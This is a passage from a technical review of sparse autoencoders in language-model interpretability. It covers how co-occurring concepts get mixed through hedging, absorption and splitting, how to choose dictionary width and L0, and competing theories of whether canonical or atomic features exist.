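Co-occurrence can also lead a model to form a feature it would otherwise lack. Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones in a language model's activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this separation arises because true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false ones beside other false ones. A model that registers one statement as false can then better predict the next.

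Their evidence from real text is weak. In 2,913 labelled news articles, 2.09% of event mentions carried a "certain-false" label. Two mentions from the same article both carried it 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But labels of this kind mark events that an article presents as not having happened. An accurate report of a cancelled match would count, so the figures are a poor measure of false statements.

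The toy model is more informative. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies improves the prediction of the second attribute by an average of

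$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer can gain this advantage. The model memorizes which attribute belongs to which subject. It then adds the predicted attribute to its internal vector and subtracts the one in the text, and does the same with the subject. When prediction and text match, these terms largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalization step then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what remains of the shorter one, including the prediction for the second attribute. The model therefore makes that prediction more confidently after a true statement. The researchers proved that in this construction, true and false statements are linearly separable at the first attribute only with the normalization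 step.

In a version that learned all its weights, with 99% of examples true, memorization took about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. It did not appear when every example was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of short factual sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text. The correct ending of a factual statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations at one layer tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis but don't show how Llama's truth direction arose, and the researchers present their mechanism as one of several ways such a direction could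 arise.

In the toy model, a "true" attribute is just the one the training text usually gives. A direction that arose this way would track agreement with common text, so it would be a poor basis for a lie detector.

### What an untrained model already provides

Some of what an SAE finds may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain 100 latents per SAE, then scored how well each explanation predicted where its latent fired. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. The scores were close to chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

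One possible reason is that random layers preserve sparse structure in their input. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zeros, multiplying by a random matrix $R$ gives $Rx = (RD)z$, which changes the directions but leaves $z$ intact. A token with a consistent vector at the input can therefore still have a recognizable one several layers later. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that regularities in the text's tokens were visible in Pythia-70M's internal vectors both before and after training, and that training did not make the vectors more predictable.

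The latents themselves did differ, responding to a wider range of tokens in the later layers of trained models but mostly to one token or a few in random models. We might therefore expect a random model to yield a latent for the word "short" but not one for "starts with S", which would have to group many unrelated token vectors. Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores can fail to detect what a trained model has learned, not that SAEs miss it.

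Later studies have found measures that do detect it. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that stability across seeds is one. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) used the same recipe to train SAEs on SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, and on a copy with random weights. It measured how unevenly the latents share the activation space. This measure stayed within 0.7% of its minimum for the random copy and was higher for the trained model at all ten layers tested, though the comparison covers only one pair of models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in models' raw dimensions, without an SAE. When the weights were random, none of the features reached its detection threshold in two models, and 11 did in a third.

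Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Explanations of this SAE's latents scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. However, this constraint still allows a direction to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting direction. When the decoder directions were random and fixed, the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Training therefore improves the SAE, but a high explanation score is weak evidence that training has improved it.

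None of these studies gives a percentage for how much of an SAE's output reflects the text alone. For a particular concept, the practical check is to train an SAE in the same way on a copy of the model with randomized weights and see whether a similar latent appears.

### Measuring a chosen pair

The following steps measure how often two concepts A and B, such as "December" and "Christmas", occur together and how much their directions overlap.

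1. **Count the four cases.** Label a sample of ordinary text for both concepts and record the shares with both, only A, only B and neither. Do this once per token and once per passage, since the answers can differ. If $P_A$, $P_B$ and $P_{AB}$ are the shares with A, with B and with both, the normalized measure that Karkada and colleagues use is

$$M = \frac{P_{AB} - P_A P_B}{\tfrac12\,(P_{AB} + P_A P_B)}$$

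This is 0 for independent concepts and lies between −2 and 2. It is 0.46 for the positively correlated pair in the earlier table and 1.2 for the parent and child. Any report of $M$ should also include all four shares.

2. **Estimate each direction without the other concept.** Take activations from the layer the SAE reads. Subtract the average for "neither" from the average for "only A" to get $w_A$, and do the same with "only B" for $w_B$. Use a separate half of the "neither" examples for each, because sharing them would make the two estimates look more alike. The simpler method of comparing all texts with A to all texts without it gives

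$$w_A + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]\, w_B$$

   if other features are balanced. Suppose Christmas appears in 60% of passages about December and 2% of the rest. The estimate for "December" then contains $0.58\,w_B$. Even if the model kept the two concepts at right angles with equal lengths, this estimate would have a cosine of 0.50 with "Christmas".

3. **Remove the background and compare.** Lu and colleagues found that the type of prompt could dominate measurements of overlap, so they subtracted the average activation for each type first. After doing this, compute the cosine between $w_A$ and $w_B$. Compare it with the cosines for unrelated pairs of similar frequency, and with the cosine between two estimates of $w_A$ from separate halves of the data. If those two estimates disagree, there are too few examples.

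4. **Test the exceptions.** Train one probe for A on ordinary text and another on equal numbers of all four cases, then score both on new "only A" and "only B" examples. If only the second succeeds, the model keeps the concepts apart and the first probe was relying on B. If both fail, a linear reading at that layer cannot separate them.

5. **Repeat with random weights.** Overlap that also appears in a random copy of the model probably comes from the tokens and not from anything the model learned.

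| Co-occurrence | Overlap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model may have merged the concepts, and a blended latent may be accurate |
| High | Low | The model keeps them apart, so a blended latent is a fault of the SAE |
| Low | High | The model may be reusing space, or the concepts may share a quantity such as location |
| Low | Low | Co-occurrence is unlikely to explain a blended latent |

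Many pairs will fall between these cases, and partial overlap makes an SAE more likely to blend them because blending then causes less reconstruction error. If two directions of length 1 have cosine $c$, an even blend leaves a squared error of $(1-c)/2$ when only one feature is present. This error is 0.5 when the directions are at right angles but only 0.05 when their cosine is 0.9, even though the model still represents the two concepts separately.

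## Setting dictionary size and sparsity so that correlated concepts are not mixed

If a model represents two concepts separately but an SAE latent blends them, the first settings to check are the SAE's width and L0. When either is too low, the SAE leaves some features out of its reconstruction, and training can reduce the error by partly mixing these features into the latents of others that usually occur with them.

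### One latent for two features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues study SAEs with too few latents. Their smallest example has a parent feature A and a child feature B at right angles, both of length 1, and an SAE with a single latent. A appears alone on 30% of inputs, A and B appear together on 10%, and neither appears on the rest. Ideally the latent would point along A and ignore B. The SAE would then have a squared error of 1 whenever B appears, or 0.10 averaged over all inputs.

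A tilted latent does better. Suppose the encoder and decoder share one direction $u$ of length 1 and there are no offsets. The reconstruction of $x$ is $(u \cdot x)\,u$, and the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 - u^{\top} M u, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first term is 0.5 regardless of the latent, so the best $u$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is 0.430, which reduces the error to 0.070. The eigenvector is tilted from A toward B by an angle $\theta$ of about 17 degrees, where $\tan 2\theta = 0.2/0.3$. The tilt raises the error on inputs with A alone from 0 to 0.08 but lowers the error on inputs with both from 1 to 0.45. Because errors are squared, one large error counts more than several small ones, so the tilt lowers the overall error.

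If A appears alone with probability $p$ and alongside B with probability $q$, the same calculation gives $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. The tilt is zero only when B, the child concept, never appears. If we swap the probabilities, so that A appears alone on 10% of inputs and alongside B on 30%, the tilt is 40 degrees, close to the 45 degrees of an even blend.

Chanin and colleagues also trained a single-latent SAE on a parent feature A and a child feature B, with A alone active on 20% of inputs and both active on 5%. The formula predicts that the latent's B component will be 0.24 times its A component. In the trained SAE, the ratio was about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

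### Which correlations cause hedging

Parent and child features are an extreme case of correlation. A rougher calculation covers the other relations. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 whenever A is present and never otherwise, and the SAE has a free offset. The best offset is the average activation without A, and the best decoder direction is the average with A minus the average without it:

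$$w_A + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]\, w_B$$

This matches the earlier result for comparing all texts with A to all texts without A. The SAE effectively makes that comparison when B has no latent of its own. The table applies the formula to the four pairs that Chanin and colleagues trained on.

| Relation | Predicted share of B | What the single latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
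|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | A alone | There is nothing to fix |
| Positively correlated | +0.1 | A plus some B | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | −0.1 | A minus some B | No |
| Parent (A) and child (B) | +0.2 | A plus some B | No |

The last column depends on whether the mixing makes the latent fire more often. With positive correlation, a latent that contains some B also fires on inputs with B alone, and those extra firings increase the penalty. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixing in this case, but 0.001 did not. A child never appears without its parent, so adding some of the child causes no extra firings. Subtracting some of a negatively correlated feature also causes none.

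Even with independent features, the SAE's decoder offset contained B at strength 0.2, which is how often B fired. An offset acts like a latent that is always on, so it contains the average of every feature that has no latent.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features exactly in the positive and negative cases, even with the weak penalty. Correlation alone was therefore not enough to cause mixing in these examples. (For a parent and child, a second latent brings absorption instead.)

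With the earlier figures for December and Christmas, the formula predicts that a "December" latent will contain 0.58 of the Christmas direction if the SAE has no "Christmas" latent. So when a latent looks promising, it is worth checking whether the dictionary also has one for the co-occurring concept.

Among co-occurring concepts, the rare ones are the most likely to be missing from the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained four SAE designs on artificial data in which a few features were frequent and most were rare. All four explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

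### Hedging in language models

Nobody can compare a real SAE with the true features, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. The old latent's decoder direction should then change along the direction of the new latent. They examined the decoder because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

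They trained an SAE with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens and made a copy with $N = 64$ extra latents. They then trained both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two versions in the decoder direction of original latent $i$. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}}) \rVert - \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{rand}}) \rVert \Big)$$

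where $\text{Proj}$ gives the part of $\delta_i$ that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new latents, or by 64 random directions. A value above zero means the original latents moved along the new ones more than they would along random directions.

The researchers applied this to SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and checked the results on Llama-3.2-1B. Hedging fell steeply with width and was especially high at 4,096 latents and below, but no SAE eliminated it, even at 65,536. The choice of layer made little difference. L0 mattered less than width, though BatchTopK SAEs showed somewhat more hedging when L0 was very low. They also showed more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty suppresses positive mixing.

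These scores are useful for ranking SAEs, but they don't measure how much of each latent is contaminated. The score depends on $N$ and keeps rising until about 250 latents have been added. It reflects only features that the new latents pick up. The random baseline is also easy to exceed, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both new latents and ordinary drift between two training runs will tend to lie along those directions. Part of the excess could therefore be unrelated to hedging.

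In a case study, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 and continued training. The new latent fired on CSS stylesheets in web pages. Among the existing latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets, had the largest drop in its component along the new latent's direction. Since "rel" can link other things too, the pair looks much like a parent and child, and the "rel" latent had apparently contained some CSS until CSS had its own latent. This is a single example, which the researchers chose because its change was the largest, but the theory would predict this pair.

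### Too few latents allowed to fire

Making the SAE wider doesn't help if it can't use the latents it has. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave SAEs a latent for every feature and varied only L0. Their "true L0" is the average number of features actually active on an input, which is known exactly for artificial data.

Their small test has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each is active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, only 10% too low. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of $f_0$ but not of one another's features. When the correlation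 was −0.4, that component was negative. Stronger correlations produced more mixing, and zero correlation produced none. With an L0 below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing probabilities that declined from 0.345 to 0.05. The true L0 was 11, and an SAE with that L0 again recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for the most frequent features were affected most. This SAE still reconstructed the data much better than one built by hand from the correct directions and also limited to an L0 of 5, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88.

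They proved that this has to happen, starting with two features, A and B, and an SAE that can fire only one of its two latents per input. Suppose A appears alone on 40% of inputs, A and B appear together on 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The correct latents leave an average error of 0.40, because one feature is lost whenever both are present. Replacing the A latent with a 6-to-4 mixture of A and B cuts the error to 0.154. Keeping the A latent and replacing the B latent with an even blend of the two features would cut it to zero, since B never appears alone.

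A second theorem extends the result to any number of features. Suppose latent $i$ fires on some tokens where feature $j$ is present but $j$'s own latent is not selected. Tilting latent $i$ toward $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error on those tokens by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On other tokens, the tilt adds error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the reduction is larger than the added error, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it.

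The proof assumes an SAE without offsets, and its formula always favours adding some of feature $j$, whether the two features are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent. In the experiments, the SAEs had offsets, and the mixing followed the sign of the correlation and vanished when the features were uncorrelated. This is probably because the offset already supplies the average amount of each dropped feature, leaving only departures from the average for the latents to reconstruct.

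Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 also helps explain why steering with SAE latents often works poorly. Raising a mixed latent in a model adds several correlated features, possibly in combinations that never occurred in its training. It also subtracts other features, and the negative of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the model. They did not test this explanation with steering experiments.

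### Why the standard comparison rewards wrong dictionaries

Papers on new SAE designs usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. Comparing designs this way makes the choice of L0 a preference between a shorter description and a more accurate one. That would be reasonable if lowering L0 only made the SAE drop its weakest latents, without changing the latents' directions.

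In the 50-feature test, the correct dictionary had a higher reconstruction error than the trained one at L0 values below 11. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* reports that at an L0 of 1, the trained latents had almost no relation to the true features but still had the lower error. A training method that always found the correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a plot of reconstruction error against L0 than one that mixed features, and researchers would discard it.

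The problem persists in larger and messier data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, parent-and-child trees and a true L0 of 34. With stronger correlations, SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. Better reconstruction can therefore be a sign of mixing. Reconstruction error is still useful for spotting a failed training run, but it doesn't show which of two working SAEs has cleaner latents.

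### Too many latents allowed to fire

A high L0 causes a different kind of error. Take two features A and B at right angles and replace the correct latents with $u = w_A - c\,w_B$ and $v = w_B - c\,w_A$, for any $c$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$w_A = \frac{u + c\,v}{1 - c^2}, \qquad w_B = \frac{v + c\,u}{1 - c^2}$$

so the wrong pair reconstructs every input exactly, with no negative latent values. It needs two latents even when only one feature is present. A tight limit on L0 would rule it out, but under a loose limit the wrong pair and the right one are equally good, and nothing in the reconstruction loss favours the right one.

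The post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* compares the errors from setting L0 too low and too high on 20 features, of which about five are active at a time. One of the features is positively correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the SAE had no latent for that feature and mixed it into all the other latents. At 6, a few latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but with no consistent pattern. Setting L0 too low most damaged the latents for frequent features, while setting it too high most damaged those for rare ones.

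An L0 that is too low seems harder to correct than one that is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data while gradually moving L0 to the correct value of 11. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. They suggest that mixed latents form a local minimum that the SAE cannot easily leave. It therefore makes sense to start with L0 above the intended value and lower it during training.

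Another option is to train for two values of L0 at once. The 20-feature post added the reconstruction loss at an L0 of 8 to the loss at an L0 of 4. Some mixing remained when the two losses had equal weight, but the SAE recovered every feature when the loss at the higher L0 had 20 times the weight, even though neither L0 value was correct. This was one small test, and the method still requires choosing the two L0 values and the weight.

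### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

When L0 is wrong in either direction, latents share components that they shouldn't, so their decoder directions overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. For an SAE with $h$ latents,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big\lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \big\rvert$$

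If two latents with otherwise perpendicular directions each contain the same extra feature with weight 0.3, their cosine is 0.09 instead of 0. On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when the researchers placed the features in 40 dimensions, which made the true directions overlap slightly.

For SAEs with only 25 latents for the 50 features, the measure was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. A narrower SAE therefore needs a lower L0, and a value that worked at one width may be wrong at another. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own, so choosing L0 well does not make up for a lack of width. In the larger benchmark, where SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an L0 of 25 likewise seemed to suit most designs, although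 the true value was 34.

The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama, the curve of $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0 values, then rose sharply as L0 fell further. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise came at an L0 of about 200, where k-sparse probes also performed best across more than 100 labelled tasks.

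On layer 12 of Gemma, the measure was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs performed much better when L0 was too high, possibly because each latent has its own threshold. In the artificial data, JumpReLU training settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

Most of the open SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100. If the right L0 for Gemma-2-2B is about 200, many published latents for that model probably mix correlated concepts. The survey is only weak evidence of mixing in other models, because the right L0 depends on the model, the layer and the width.

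To use the measure on a new model:

1. **Fix the width first.** Choose the largest dictionary that is practical, bearing in mind that splitting and absorption get worse with width.
2. **Train a series of SAEs that differ only in L0.** For a model of Gemma-2-2B's size, a range from about 10 to several hundred would cover the values discussed above. Use more than one seed if possible.
3. **Plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ and read it from right to left.** Choose the L0 just before the curve turns sharply upward. The lowest point is less reliable when the curve is flat.
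4. **Check the choice with labelled probes.** Include the concept of interest, and test it on examples where its usual companion is absent.
5. **Repeat the series if the width changes.**

Step 2 takes the most compute, since each SAE in the Gemma and Llama comparison was trained on 500 million tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run to minimize $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve is nearly flat above the right L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds slowly to changes in L0, and letting L0 drop too low even briefly can do lasting damage to the SAE.

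Another difficulty with an L1 penalty is that raising $\lambda$ may not lower L0. In Plascencia's experiment with half the features in nested pairs, making the penalty 100 times stronger raised the share of active latents from 31% to 48%. The latents matched the true features best at an intermediate penalty, but far too many were still active, so the failure of his SAEs isn't evidence against the advice to match the true L0.

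### What is uncertain without a true L0

The evidence that an L0 of 200 is about right for Gemma is that two indirect measures agree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the agreement is imperfect, particularly at high L0, and recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. The probing tasks cover concepts that people thought to label, and these concepts may need a different L0 from the rest of the dictionary.

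It is also hard to tell from $c_{\text{dec}}$ whether a particular pair of concepts is mixed, because the measure averages over all pairs of latents, and an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If one feature leaks into 300 latents with a weight of 0.3, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises by less than 0.00001, while chance overlap between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions already averages about 0.017. A dictionary with an excellent score could easily have a "December" latent with a large Christmas component.

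The theory behind $c_{\text{dec}}$ assumes that the model's own features are at right angles to each other. If the model represents "December" and "Christmas" with similar directions, as the autoencoder trained on word lists did, a correct dictionary will have overlapping directions too. The SAE with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ could then be one that separates such features more than the model does. No experiment has yet tested $c_{\text{dec}}$ on data where features that fire together also point in similar directions.

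A single L0 may not suit every latent. On layer 12 of Gemma, the researchers looked at how strongly each decoder direction projected onto ordinary activations. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very large projections also appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and still too low for others.

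The right number of active latents probably also varies between tokens. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates the complexity of each text with a linear probe and lets more latents fire on complex texts. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number for each input during training, which takes more compute. But a complex text does not necessarily contain more active features, and a number learned by minimizing reconstruction error could still lead latents to mix correlated concepts.

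The artificial tests also simplify the question, because each feature in them is clearly on or off. A commenter on the 20-feature post asked what happens if a model has almost endlessly many features, each rarer or less important than the last. The reply was that only a few should be active on any one input, however many exist. That may be true, but if many features are faintly active at once, the number depends on how weak an activation we still count. Choosing L0 then partly means deciding which features matter, and capturing a concept that the model represents only weakly may require a higher L0 than the one that suits the dictionary as a whole.

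## Reading a larger dictionary in which concepts have split

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but can make a concept harder to find. A concept that had one latent in a narrow SAE may have several in a wide one, or appear to have none. The wide SAE's more specific latents may match finer concepts in the model, or they may combine concepts that occur together. Researchers disagree about which is usually the case, and the answer affects how much a wider dictionary can help.

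### The first reports

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. The smallest SAE had one latent for base64, a format that writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

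Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They had not expected to find this distinction in the model. The split also matched differences in the model's predictions. For example, the digit latent gave much less support to another digit next, probably because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token.

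The splits did not form a tidy tree, because latents in one SAE could both split and merge in the next. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of "true features", many of them very similar to one another, and that a smaller dictionary covers each group of similar features with a broader latent. If so, the most specific latents are the true features, and a smaller dictionary gives a usable summary of them.

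### Testing for a split

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues measured splitting with k-sparse probes. They fit a probe for a concept, allowed it one more latent, and counted a split if the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after looking at clear cases of splitting, where the score rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

Their example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Two latents had encoder directions close to the probe for "starts with L". One fired on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with capital "L", and a probe using both latents scored clearly better than a probe using only one. For N, adding a second latent made little difference. Letters split more often in Gemma Scope SAEs with lower L0.

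The test can miss small pieces of a split concept. Suppose the best latent never fires wrongly but covers only a share $r$ of the concept, and a second latent covers the rest. Adding the second latent raises F1 by $(1-r)/(1+r)$, from $2r/(1+r)$ to 1. The increase exceeds 0.03 only if the second latent covers more than about 6% of the concept's cases. The word "short" makes up far less than 6% of tokens starting with S, so the test would not count its latent as part of a split.

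### When a split misleads

Chanin and colleagues say the "L" split is not necessarily a problem. Both latents are easy to identify, and some uses may need the distinction between them. To detect any token starting with L, we can check whether either latent fires. A split like this is harmless if the latents together cover the concept and the user has found all of them.

Splitting becomes misleading when someone mistakes one latent for the whole concept. The lowercase latent could have excellent precision and convincing top examples, yet miss every capital letter.

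An SAE can also lack a latent for a general concept that the model represents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that in an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty, no latent fires only when another latent is already firing. A "base64" latent therefore cannot coexist with an "ASCII text in base64" latent that fires on a subset of the same tokens, even if the model represents both concepts. The SAE has to split the general concept into more specific latents, so finding only those latents is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

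Absorption is harder to notice than an ordinary split because a general latent remains and seems to work but fails on a few specific cases.

### The case against a canonical dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce a definitive list of a model's concepts. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

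To test whether narrower SAEs are complete, they added latents from wider SAEs, a method they call stitching. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it supplies information that the narrow SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the two SAEs already overlap there, so the stitched SAE counts the same information twice. They sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the narrower SAE, because latents below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction in GPT-2.

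In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the wider SAE's latents fell below that threshold. One fired on the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the narrower SAE. The narrower SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's was 0.29 higher. Wider SAEs therefore capture new information as well as splitting existing latents.

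Other latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in the narrower ones, which suggests that they combine the concepts those latents represent. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe every input with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours the nine even though they add no information.

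Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE approximates each direction using a few shared components, called meta-latents. They applied one with 2,304 meta-latents to a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using about four meta-latents per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

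These results show that latents share components, but they don't show that "Einstein" is only a combination of them. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model could also have its own Einstein feature and place it near "scientist" because the two occur together, as the autoencoder trained on word lists did with "Christmas" and "December". The meta-SAE would then find a "scientist" component even if the first SAE had not combined any features. The latent for the Android operating system has a component for Californian cities, which looks more like an effect of co-occurrence than part of the concept.

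Leask and colleagues do not rule out canonical units. They recommend trying SAEs of several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They tested only two models and no very large SAEs.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They postulate a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model has $M$ features with fixed directions $a_i$, and every activation is exactly the sum of these directions weighted by their strengths $z_i$. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough to recover the strengths from the sum. Formally, the matrix $A$ whose columns are the directions must satisfy $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries.

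Their uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that describes every input exactly and has equally distinct directions. It assumes that every set of $K$ features occurs together and that their strengths vary freely enough. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can use fewer active features per input, however large it is. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features in total must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs. A dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must have the same features, possibly in a different order.

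Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an invented vocabulary. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, they would need that word plus another for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be more useful.

The theorem does not apply to the coloured shapes because they violate its assumption. No input is both blue and red, and the strengths never vary, so nine combined latents can describe every input with one active at a time. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely a model's features combine in real text.

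An SAE usually has fewer latents than the model has features, and it only approximates the activations. Peng and colleagues cover this case with what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features outside the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every feature for which

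$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the SAE gets wider, $T(m)$ shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features, while the common ones stay. The guarantee is weak, however. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an SAE four times as wide is guaranteed only about twice as many features.

### What the theory assumes about co-occurrence

For any two features, the recovery principle requires each to appear without the other at least a share $\rho$ of the time, so it excludes features that always occur together. In the proof, $C$ grows in proportion to $1/\rho$ when $\rho$ is small. If "December" appeared without "Christmas" in 1% of cases instead of 10%, "December" would need to be about ten times as common for the same guarantee to hold.

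The requirement also excludes nested features, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for them. Each family has a parent and two children, and whenever the parent is active, exactly one child is active too. A wide enough SAE has a latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child. The theorem does not guarantee their directions, because for a parent $P$, a child $C$ and any $\lambda \ge 0$,

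$$z_P\,a_P + z_C\,a_C = (z_P + \lambda z_C)\,a_P + z_C\,(a_C - \lambda a_P)$$

Both sides give the same activation with the same two latents firing. A negative $\lambda$ would put some of the parent's direction into the child's latent, as absorption does. For example, if both strengths are always 1 and $\lambda = -1$, the parent's latent stops firing whenever the child is present. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the child is stronger than the parent on some inputs, where the parent's latent would have to be negative. This assumption may not fit features such as spelling, which a token either has or lacks.

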